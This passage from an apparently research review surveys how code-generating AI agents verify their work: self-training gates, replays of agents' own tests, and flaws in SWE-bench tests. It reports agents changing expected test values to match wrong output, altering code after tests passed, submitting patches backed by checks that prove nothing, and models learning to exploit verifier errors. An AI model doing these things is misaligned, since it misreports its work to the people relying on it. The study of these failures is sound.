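Some training loops have no teacher. A model writes code, a gate selects some of it, and the developers train the next version on the selected code. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran five rounds of this loop with four small code models, training each model on 5,000 of its own programs per round.

The study compared training without a gate to training with two kinds of gate. The outside gates were fixed rules. One accepted code that compiled, and the other rejected code that was very short or repetitive. The self-gates used the model's own scores. One kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter it most strongly rated "good" rather than "bad".

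The table gives the share of tasks solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. For each model, it shows the outside gate and the self-gate that ended with the best HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before training | No gate | Best outside gate | Best self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17% / 29% | 7% / 2% | 8% / 3% | 10% / 6% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27% / 49% | 10% / 17% | 9% / 10% | 12% / 7% |
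| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37% / 58% | 4% / 8% | 10% / 13% | 12% / 7% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 29% / 39% | 13% / 21% | 17% / 9% | 13% / 18% |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every gate, including gates that used verification from outside the model. Self-gates had the best final HumanEval+ score in three of the four models, and two of the models did best on MBPP+ with no gate. These results don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training requires outside verification.

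The paper's theorem is better supported. It states that if a self-gate accepts everything the model is likely to write at the same rate, training with the gate is identical to training without it. This is the case *t* = *f*, where accepted programs are correct no more often than rejected ones. A self-gate may drift towards this state as the model changes, because the model that writes worse code also scores it.

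There are some signs of such drift. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-gate selected passed a basic execution check, compared with 33.4% without a gate, so the self-gate did not help select code that ran. For SantaCoder, the share of programs that passed the predictability gate rose from 17% to 24% over the five rounds while its test scores fell. But the gate based on "good" and "bad" always kept a quarter of the programs, so its acceptance rate could not show whether it was becoming more lenient.

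The compile gate is structurally independent of the model, and drift cannot weaken it. It raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's training programs that passed the execution check to 89.8%. But a program can compile and run without solving its task, so the gate's *t* and *f* for correctness may be close. Mixing 5% of fresh, verified code into the training data did not prevent the decline either. Since the models declined so much with every kind of selection, the training procedure itself may have caused much of the decline.

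### Training that improved the generator

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*The Verifier is the Curriculum*, 2026) obtained the opposite result with a gate that tested what they wanted the model to learn. Their model, Qwen3-14B, wrote complete video game projects, and the gate accepted a project only if the game engine could launch it without errors. On game types absent from the training data, the share of projects that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% over three rounds.

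The researchers then replaced the gate with a lenient one that only checked whether the engine could open the project. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those would launch cleanly. After one round of training on the same number of accepted projects, the whole gain was lost, with a launch rate of 8.6% compared with 13.6% under the strict gate.

A game can launch without following its instructions. A separate model that had no part in the training judged whether the projects followed theirs. By its judgments, the share of projects that both launched and followed their instructions rose from 5.0% to 14.4%, so the improvement went beyond the property that the gate tested.

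Two features of the procedure may help explain why this model improved while those in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* declined. Each round started from the original model instead of the last version, and the training data always included 111 human-approved example projects. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much each feature mattered.

**Effect of false acceptances.** In a second experiment, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on sets of 1,300 solutions to programming problems and controlled what share of each set was correct.

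| Correct solutions in the training set | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was roughly proportional to the precision of the accepted solutions. Rejecting correct solutions had almost no effect. When the researchers hid three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but still filled the training set, the result changed by only 0.03 points. For this kind of training, a low *t* is therefore acceptable if the generator can produce enough candidates, and it makes sense to reduce *f* even if that lowers *t*. A low *t* is more harmful in a repair loop, because the repair step may break each correct candidate that the gate rejects.

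The advice does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model also learns to avoid what the verifier rejects. When the researchers switched to such a method, training pushed the model away from correct solutions that the verifier had rejected.

The type of error matters as well as its frequency. The wrong solutions in the experiment with 1,300 programs were ordinary failures, but a generator in reinforcement learning can discover what its verifier tends to miss. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning, random verdict errors mostly slow learning, but errors that the model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. A verifier's *f* may therefore be higher on the trained model's outputs than on a fixed set of outputs measured before training.

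## Replays and audits of what agents' own checks establish

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the errors, the instructions or the kind of check. Recorded runs make it possible to study the checks that agents choose for themselves. A log may record that a test passed, but it doesn't reveal whether the code was correct at that moment, and the agent may have changed the code afterwards. Researchers can find out by rebuilding the state that the agent was checking:

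1. They find the point in the log where the agent had a complete candidate or ran a check.
2. They repeat the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment.
3. They run a trusted evaluator, such as the benchmark's hidden tests, on the result.
4. They compare its verdict with that of the agent's own check.

This gives *t* and *f* for the agent's checks, as well as the precision of the candidates they pass, called *pass reliability*. A simpler audit compares the final submission with the checks that came before it, without the rebuilding.

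### What a pass meant for ten terminal agents

Luo and colleagues replayed runs of ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task. Three language models read each log without seeing the official result. They marked the command that first produced a complete candidate and recorded whether the agent then checked it and whether the checks exposed an error. In one run, the task was to complete a formal proof that addition is commutative. The proof checker rejected the agent's first attempt, so the agent corrected one step and recompiled. The replay confirmed that the first proof was wrong, and the official evaluator accepted the second.

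On average, the agents checked 99.5% of their complete candidates, although the instructions never asked them to. This count includes checks as minimal as listing a file to see that it exists. The checks exposed an error in 61.4% of wrong candidates, and 92.7% of the candidates with an exposed error were wrong. Only 51.5% of the candidates that passed were correct.

Passing the check raised the probability that a candidate was correct considerably, from 31.9% for first candidates to a pass reliability of 51.5%. The one-gate formula gives 52.3% with the average rates, slightly different from the reported figure, because the average of the ten agents' ratios differs from the ratio of their averages.

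| Agent's model | First candidates correct (*p*) | Wrong candidates detected | Passed candidates correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
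| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passes were less than half as reliable because so few of its candidates were correct. If GPT-5.5's candidates had been correct as rarely as Qwen3.5-9B's, its pass reliability would have been 20%. The stronger models' lower detection rates fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that a strong generator's errors are harder to catch.

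The error signals also look more reliable because few candidates are correct. If a stronger generator got nine in ten candidates right and the checks had the same error rates, more than half of the error signals would be false alarms.

In *FeatureArc*, where agents extend the same program in several stages, Wang and colleagues also found that the reliability of a passing self-test depended on whether the previous stage had succeeded. When it had, 71.3% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with only 24.5% when it had failed. They also compared runs of the same task and stage that ended with different self-test results. Runs with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, and runs with a failing one 47.9%, so the self-test result was only weakly related to correctness once the task was held fixed.

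### From the first candidate to the final solution

After their first candidate, the agents in the terminal study raised their average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%, and individual agents gained 14.6 to 36.5 percentage points. The agents eventually repaired 49.4% of the errors that their first checks had exposed. This repair rate *r* covers everything the agent did until the end of the run, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for a single revision.

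GPT-5.5 also fixed some candidates whose errors its first checks had not exposed. Its first candidate was correct in 49% of runs, and in another 19% the agent repaired an error that the first checks had exposed. Together these make up 68% of runs, but the final solution was correct in 79%, so the agent must have fixed an unexposed error in at least a tenth of runs. The study counted the earliest complete attempt as the candidate even if the agent later called it preliminary, so some of the "missed" errors were in drafts the agent was still improving.

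The detection rate may also overstate how often the agents noticed errors. If a command's output visibly contradicted the task, the annotators recorded an exposed error even when the agent overlooked it. The three annotating models also made mistakes, getting 77% to 87% of the labels right on 20 runs that people had reviewed.

Across the ten agents, the correlation between repair success and final accuracy was 0.98, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of how important recovery is. But every successful repair also counts as a correct final solution, and models that repair well tend to solve tasks well in the first place, so the correlation is weak evidence of what better repair alone would achieve.

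The errors that matter most for a gate are those left at submission. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that 59% of ten coding models' failures to fulfil a request came after a clean local test run (47% to 77% across models). This is higher than the 39% of wrong first candidates that escaped detection in the terminal study. The tasks differ, but the share should rise between first candidate and submission if agents keep working until their tests pass.

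### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues used these results to design a training method. A smaller student model works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution. A stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment with instructions to check the candidate, repair any defects and check again. The researchers keep only the runs that end in a correct solution, delete the instructions, and train the student on the teacher's part of each one. The student learns to check and repair the kind of work it produces.

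They compared this with the usual method, in which the student learns from runs the teacher completed alone. Both training sets covered the same tasks, about 7,500 for each model. The table gives the share of tasks solved on TerminalBench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, in that order.

| Student | Before training | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher continues student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% / 62% | 28% / 36% | 36% / 60% |
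| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% / 71% | 55% / 64% | 63% / 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38% / 66% | 45% / 53% | 50% / 70% |

Training on the teacher's complete runs hurt all three students on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training, while the new method largely avoided this. In a separate test with the 9B model, the teacher continued candidates from different models. The student did best when the candidates were its own, solving 33.3% of terminal tasks, compared with 29.2% when they came from the teacher. Candidates from two other Qwen models gave results in between, but these varied too much from run to run to rank.

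Part of the improvement came from better first candidates, which were correct 5.5 percentage points more often after training, averaged over the three students. The average net gain after the first candidate also grew, by 7.2 points. After training, fewer than 2% of runs turned a correct first candidate into a wrong final solution. These figures don't separate better detection from better repair, so it is unclear how much *f* fell.

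### Checks that would also pass on the buggy code

A passing check is weak evidence of a repair if it would also have passed before the repair. For example, an agent fixing how a program formats dates in different languages might write a test that only confirms that the output is a string. The buggy program already returned a string, so the test would pass whether or not the patch fixed anything.

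Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how common such checks are. They recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit to the program, in 643 runs on 110 real software issues. They then separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program and reran each check on the original buggy code, the code with the agent's patch as it stood when the check first ran, and the code with the developers' fix.

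Of 3,730 checks, 797 had not passed in the original run, 370 could not be compared across the versions, and 15 gave a different result when repeated on the same patch. The other 2,548 had passed on the agent's patch and fell into four groups.

| Result on buggy code | Result on developers' fix | What the check tests | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | A difference between the bug and both fixes | 1,007 |
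| Fails | Fails | A change that the agent made and the developers did not | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | Something that already worked | 1,141 |
| Passes | Fails | Behaviour that the developers' fix changed | 30 |

The last two groups make up 46.0% of these passing checks. They provide no evidence that the patch fixed the reported bug, though they can still help show whether it broke something that already worked. They are a problem when an agent has no other evidence. Xu and Wu use the term *evidence-inadequate closure* for cases where the agent submits a patch after at least one comparable check passes, but every such passing check would also have passed on the buggy code. This happened in 23.8% of the runs in which the agent worked without intervention.

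A more informative check doesn't guarantee success either, since it may cover only one symptom of the bug. In the same runs, 72.9% had at least one check that failed on the buggy code, but the agent resolved the issue in only 65.9%. At least 7% of runs therefore failed despite such a check.

The kind of evidence did help predict which runs would succeed. A statistical model given only general facts about the tasks ranked a successful run above a failed one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding information about the checks raised this to 69%. The relationship may not be causal, because an agent that understands an issue well is likely to write both a better patch and a better test.

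The 46% figure could be too high for whole runs, since it leaves out checks from before the first edit, when an agent may reproduce the bug. The figure also depends on the developers' fix being a good standard, although an issue may have several valid fixes. This second problem has little effect on the estimate of evidence-inadequate closure, which depends mainly on whether the checks fail on the buggy code.

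### Telling the agent what its check would have shown

An agent always has the original code, so a system can run this comparison while the agent is working. Xu and Wu tested whether telling agents the result changes what they do. They ran each issue twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent worked as usual. In the second, it received a generic reminder after each passing check that the check might cover only part of the issue. In the third, it received a message of similar length and tone that also included whether the check passed on the buggy code.

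| Share of runs | No message | Generic reminder | Result on buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-inadequate closure | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one check that fails on buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Issue resolved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder on the same issues, the specific feedback reduced evidence-inadequate closure by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, the researchers set 10 points as the smallest effect they considered important, and it is unclear from the data whether the true effect is that large. The reminder alone reduced evidence-inadequate closure by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. The extra test runs took a median of 11 seconds per run.

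Better evidence did not lead to noticeably more repairs. The difference in resolved issues between the specific feedback and the reminder was 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to +4.7. The agent may often have written a better test and then left the patch unchanged. But the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because turning a quarter of the affected runs from failures into successes would have raised the success rate by only about 2 points, well within that interval.

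Xu and Wu repeated the experiment twice on 20 of the issues. In the first replication, the same model had to write a plan before working and verify its work before submitting. Even without feedback, the rate of evidence-inadequate closure fell to 8.3%, compared with 18.9% for the same issues under the ordinary procedure. This left little room for the messages to lower it. The rate was 3.1 points lower with the specific feedback than with the reminder, which is not a clear effect.

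The second replication used GPT-5.6 Terra, for which the rate without messages was 40.5%. The generic reminder lowered it by 7.5 points, and replacing the reminder with the specific feedback raised it by 2.5. Xu and Wu conclude that the generic reminder helps more widely, while the specific feedback adds a benefit only for GPT-5.6 Sol under the ordinary procedure. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the interval for the specific feedback with Terra runs from −16 to +21 points and is compatible with an effect as large as the one in the main experiment.

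### A final gate for customer-service agents

With Xu and Wu's feedback, the agent still decides whether to submit. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studied a separate gate that accepts or rejects finished work. The agents handled simulated retail requests, such as returns and order changes, by talking to a customer and updating a database. After each conversation, a new call to the same model judged whether the task was complete. The call received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database.

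Of 229 conversations, 137 ended with a wrong result and 92 with a correct one. The gate rejected 83 of the wrong results (61%) and 16 of the correct ones (17%). The benchmark had scored every conversation before the gate ran, so the researchers could calculate the outcome with and without the gate from the same runs. The system accepted a wrong result in 21.0% of all conversations with the gate and would have done so in 57.2% without it.

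The second figure is a share of all conversations, including those that the gate rejected. The gate raised precision from roughly 41% to 61%, so about 39% of accepted results were still wrong. This is a real improvement for a check that cost less than a cent, but a shop could hardly rely on the accepted results without further review.

The gate stopped 83 wrong results but also withheld 16 correct ones. Ignoring the small cost of the check, it is worthwhile if the harm from accepting a wrong result is more than about a fifth of the value of a correct one. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gate's economic value, but they credited the system with correct results that the gate had rejected. Rejection also comes too late to prevent some of the harm, because the agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order.

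The benefit varied widely between models. The share of conversations with an accepted wrong result fell by 70 percentage points for Qwen-Turbo but only 6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with matched runs without a gate. DeepSeek made far fewer errors, so the gate had fewer to catch, and its 6-point drop could be due to chance. The large pooled reduction therefore comes mainly from weaker models. In a small pilot with airline bookings, the gate again rejected 61% of wrong results, but also 41% of correct ones (7 of 17).

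### The checks behind 249 wrong submissions

The studies so far mostly count how often wrong work passes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why it passes. The agents in the study wrote code for finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Six models worked on 17 tasks in two agent systems and submitted 249 programs that failed the benchmark's independent evaluation.

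Three language models read the log of each failed run, along with a correct program and the evaluation results, and labelled the weaknesses in the agent's checks. A fourth model decided the 145 cases where they disagreed. A run could have several labels.

| Weakness | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases missing | 73.1% | The agent tested a 3D solver only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
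| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole calculation was right |
| Same error in code and tests | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used that reading in both |
| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | The agent altered a formula after the tests had passed |
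| Test too permissive | 4.4% | The allowed error was larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would pass |

The two most common weaknesses, missing cases and overly general checks, don't explain the failures by themselves. If a program passed the agent's tests but failed the evaluation, those tests must have missed something, and the labelling models had the evaluation results showing what it was. The audit left out the 677 correct submissions, where both weaknesses may have been just as common. The 28.5% figure is more informative because it counts only cases where a specific error appears in both the program and the tests. The labelling models also agreed on this category more often than on the two most common ones.

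Of the 15 cases in which code changed after the last test, 14 came from one of the two systems. Its gate allowed submission if the agent's most recent program run had finished without an error, but did not check that the submitted code was the same, so an agent could run one version and submit another. A gate can prevent this by submitting the exact version it tested.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two models, one that wrote code and one that tested it. The tester received the specification and the compiled program, which it could run but not read. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, described problems to the coder, and decided when to submit.

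In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to compute how rubber-like material deforms and confirmed that it reproduced a known solution almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and shapes and found several failures. One test moved the whole boundary by the same distance, which should have moved every point equally, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the third version of the program passed both the tester's 27 checks and the independent evaluation.

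With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, 92.9% of submissions were correct, compared with 88.2% when the roles were reversed. When the models wrote the code in a single response without running anything, Astra was right 82.4% of the time and Fable 87.1%. The experiment had no condition in which one model wrote, ran and tested code alone in the same system, so part of the improvement may come from being able to run and revise code.

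The two pairings made 170 submissions. Sixteen were wrong, and the tester had approved all of them. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks that required the coder to write the same unusual type of triangular element from scratch. One of these tasks involved writing only that element, and 15 models working alone solved it in 4 of 75 attempts. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, which predicts that coder and tester will fail together on tasks that are hard for all agents.

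### What replays reveal about causes

A replay can test a possible cause if researchers change one thing and rerun the rest. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) did this with checks that agents had written from a specification and that had missed a violation. It replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the violation and left the pass/fail conditions unchanged. For three of the four agents, most of the missed violations still went undetected. Better inputs alone would not have helped in those cases, because the checks accepted the wrong behaviour even when it occurred.

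*VERSE* (2026) removes steps from failed runs and keeps a shortened version only if it fails the same tests as the original. Of 235 shortened runs, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's own edits, and the other five failed the same tests with no edits. This method can find steps that are enough to reproduce a failure, but not why the agent's check missed it.

The origin of the test also narrows down the cause. *Built on Broken Assumptions* examined 184 missed requests in which the agent's last test run had passed and the agent claimed success. In 93 of them, that run used the repository's existing tests. The agent may have misread these requests, but its misreading did not determine the tests' expected results. The tests did not cover what the user had asked for.

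When the agent wrote the test, replay often can't distinguish a shared blind spot from a weak check. Suppose the online shop in the opening example originally charged shipping on every order. The agent's test, which expects an order of €150 to ship free and one of €100 not to, fails on the original code and passes on the agent's patch, but fails on a correct fix, where the €100 order also ships free. In Xu and Wu's classification, it would be among the 370 checks that fail on both the buggy code and the developers' fix. That group also includes tests that depend on a harmless detail of the agent's patch, such as the wording of a message, and these produce the same three results.

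Xu and Wu count all 370 of these checks as evidence about the bug. They would therefore not count a run that relied entirely on the shipping test as evidence-inadequate closure, even though its evidence supports the wrong behaviour, so the 23.8% excludes such runs.

If an agent never tests an order of exactly €100, it may have skipped the case to save effort, or it may not have realized that the case mattered. Hamdi and colleagues would label either one a missing case, so the 28.5% with the same error in code and tests could understate how often a shared misunderstanding was the cause.

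Separating these explanations requires a crossed design like the one in the medical-image experiment, with several models writing checks for the incorrect candidates that a replay recovers.

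## Generated and official tests tried on many patches

*SWEPatchTest* comes close to such a crossed design. Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches by 23 models for 619 software tasks, had 12 coding agents write tests for each task, and ran each agent's tests on all the patches for that task. The published scores average over patches from every model, so they can't show whether an agent's tests are more lenient towards patches by its own model. But they measure *t* and *f* on far more patches per task than a single agent would produce.

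### Why passing on the reference fix is not enough

Benchmarks for test writing often accept a test if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the *reference fix*, the developers' own repair. But this checks the test on only two programs, and an agent's patch usually differs from both.

Suppose again that the online shop charges shipping on every order, and the reference fix makes orders of €100 or more ship free. A test that places a €100 order and expects free shipping fails before the fix and passes after it. It also passes if an agent wrongly removes shipping charges from every order, because it doesn't check that smaller orders are still charged. If the test also requires the exact wording of a message in the reference fix, correct patches that word the message differently fail. Lu and colleagues call the first flaw *weak specification* and the second *solution bias*, and a single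 test can have both.

Correct patches for the same bug can differ a lot. In one task, scripts for the Redis database could pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. One correct patch changed how the scripting code formats numbers, and another changed a rule in a separate conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value can accept both patches, but a test that requires a call to one particular function may reject one of them.

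### Scores on 82,579 patches

The researchers started with 1,144 tasks from three benchmarks. They used a model's ratings and a manual review to remove tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation. They also removed tasks if a panel of agents consistently reproduced the bug, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The official tests determined which patches counted as correct. Each task has an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches, not counting near-duplicates.

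Each agent gets four main scores:

- **Reference recognition** is the share of tasks on which its tests fail on the buggy program and pass on the reference fix.
- **Wrong-patch rejection** is the average share of a task's wrong patches that its tests reject.
- **Correct-patch acceptance** is the average share of a task's correct patches that its tests accept, which is *t*.
- **Joint validation** is the share of tasks on which its tests recognize the reference fix, reject every wrong patch and accept every correct one.

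A crash or timeout counts as neither acceptance nor rejection, so *f* is at most one minus the rejection rate. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent's model | Reference recognized | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with all wrong patches rejected | Tasks with all correct patches accepted | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 89% | 50% | 48% | 29% | 9.2% |
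| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 84% | 62% | 35% | 30% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 86% | 67% | 32% | 31% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 80% | 41% | 49% | 23% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 39% | 85% | 54% | 38% | 25% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests reject 88.57% of wrong patches but accept only 50.20% of correct ones. If half of the candidates are correct, at least 81% of the patches its tests accept would be correct. For Opus 5, that figure would be at least 83%, and its tests would reject only a third of the correct patches, so they would be a better filter despite the model's lower joint validation score. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the two Claude models in joint validation could also be due to chance.

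A high rejection rate can mean that the tests reject almost everything. Kimi K3's tests reject every wrong patch on 49% of tasks but recognize the reference fix on only 33%. So on at least 16% of tasks, they reject every wrong patch without recognizing the reference fix, most likely because they fail on it too.

Joint scores are so low because one wrong verdict among about 133 patches is enough to fail a task. GPT-5.6-sol's joint score of 9.2% therefore doesn't mean that its tests give the wrong verdict 91% of the time. If each verdict had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a test suite would judge all 133 patches correctly on only 26% of tasks. With 20 patches per task, the figure would be 82%. This means joint scores are comparable only between agents tested on the same patches.

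Real verdicts are far from independent. If GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected each wrong patch independently with probability 88.57%, they would almost never reject all 89 wrong patches for a task. They do so on nearly half of the tasks, so all their misses are on the remaining tasks.

The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the source of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept 79% of correct patches on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, but 34% on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. The two sources differ in too many ways to tell what causes the gap.

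### A test that errs in both directions

The Caddy web server has a setting, `default_bind`, for the network addresses it should listen on. In the reported bug, the server failed to start if this setting listed more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses and still let individual sites override the setting.

GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy server and passed on the reference fix. The test ignored order when comparing lists of addresses. The official tests check the order, so the model's test accepted a patch that they reject. The model's test also required an error when the setting was empty. The official tests don't require this, so the model's test rejected a patch that they accept. Across all the patches for this task, it rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. If there were equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, about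 59% of the patches it accepted would be correct.

The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or an empty setting. The model added a requirement of its own, and the official tests arguably did too. The "wrong" patch that the model's test accepted may do everything the issue asked for.

### Training on tests selected by these scores

Lu and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples. Their baseline was Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on recorded software repairs. They then added recorded runs of another model writing tests, and selected those runs either by reference recognition alone or by the rejection, acceptance and joint scores. The last column of the table gives the average share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the trained model solved.

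| Training data | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | 21% | 25% | 1.29% | 67.5% |
| Plus tests chosen by reference recognition | 59% | 44% | 2.26% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests chosen by the other three scores | 64% | 50% | 3.23% | 70.2% |
| Plus twice as many chosen by those scores | 72% | 52% | 3.88% | 71.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding any test-writing examples at all. The baseline's low rates of both rejection and acceptance suggest that many of its tests never produced a usable verdict, so the model probably learned in part to write tests that run.

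The evidence for the better selection method is weaker. With the same amount of data, it raised joint validation from 14 to 20 of 619 tasks, and the researchers did not test this difference directly. The gains of five to six percentage points in rejection and acceptance are more convincing. The method's advantage in solving issues was less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The study also had no model trained on an equal amount of extra repair data, so some of the improvement in repair may come from additional training of any kind.

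### Wrong patches that pass the official tests

The developers who fixed an issue usually wrote its official tests to check their own change, so these tests can have the same gaps as generated ones. When 93 professional developers screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, they looked mainly for vague descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions, so tests that accept wrong patches could easily pass this screening.

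*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write more tests for Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. Two of the researchers reviewed cases where an agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results, and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified. One task required a plotting library to fit a curve to data with missing values. The official test covered only the case where both variables had missing values, and one agent's patch raised an error when only one variable did.

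UTBoost also found a fault in the program that read the test logs. The program could not handle entries that ran over two lines, and in one case it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. After correcting the program, the researchers found 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Inadequate tests and misread logs together accounted for 345 such patches, with overlaps counted once.

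A later study found many more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for Verified in four steps:

1. The model writes extra tests from the issue, the reference fix and the official tests, then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference fix.
2. It adds tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests do not run.
3. It writes variants of the reference fix with a subtle error that the official tests miss. A majority vote of three models decides whether each variant really behaves differently.
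4. It adds tests that reject the faulty variants and loosens tests that reject harmless ones.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

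Some of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. In the Django web framework, a "Save as new" button lets users create a copy of a record. One task required the button to appear for anyone with permission to add records, but an agent's patch also required permission to change them. The official tests did not include a user who could add records but not change them.

There is no clear sign that the added tests, which GPT-5 wrote, were easier for GPT-5's own patches to pass. The three leading agents listed as using GPT-5 lost 10.6, 15.2 and 16.0 percentage points, compared with an average loss of 14.56.

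### Whether the added tests reject valid patches

The added tests were sometimes too closely tied to the reference fix, despite steps meant to prevent this. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference fix shortened displayed values to 42 characters, so an added test rejected anything longer, although the issue set no limit.

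The 19.78% figure comes from the tests after the researchers corrected these cases. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from the tasks whose generated tests had needed correction, which are about a tenth of all tasks.

Of the 500 tasks, 53 (10.6%) have an overly specific test. Yu, Cao and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but it is not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring that share would require establishing which patches are correct without relying on either set of tests.

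Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to other errors. This supports the view that most rejections are justified, but sorting patches by type of error is a weaker check than asking outside reviewers whether each rejection is fair.

Some rejections depend on how strictly one reads the task description. Another Django task required passing a database password to an external tool in a new way. The official tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed them failed an added test that used other types of password, such as a number. The reference fix converts the password to text, but the description, as the study summarizes it, does not mention passwords that aren't text. A careful reviewer might want the conversion but still agree that a patch without it resolves the issue.

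### Correct patches that fail the official tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that it did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any patch without a function of that name fails, even if it resolves the issue.

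OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are sound, about 16% of Verified's tasks are flawed.

A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not. Although the agent never saw the tests while working, its training had made them less independent.

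OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, inadequate test coverage was the problem engineers named most often. In SWE-ABS, by contrast, 97 of 150 sampled Pro tasks had at least one patch that passed the official tests but failed the added ones.

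These figures measure different things. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and looked for flaws serious enough to make a result meaningless. SWE-ABS counted a task if its tests rejected at least one patch, and sampled only tasks that at least one agent had solved.

### What this means for studies that rely on official tests

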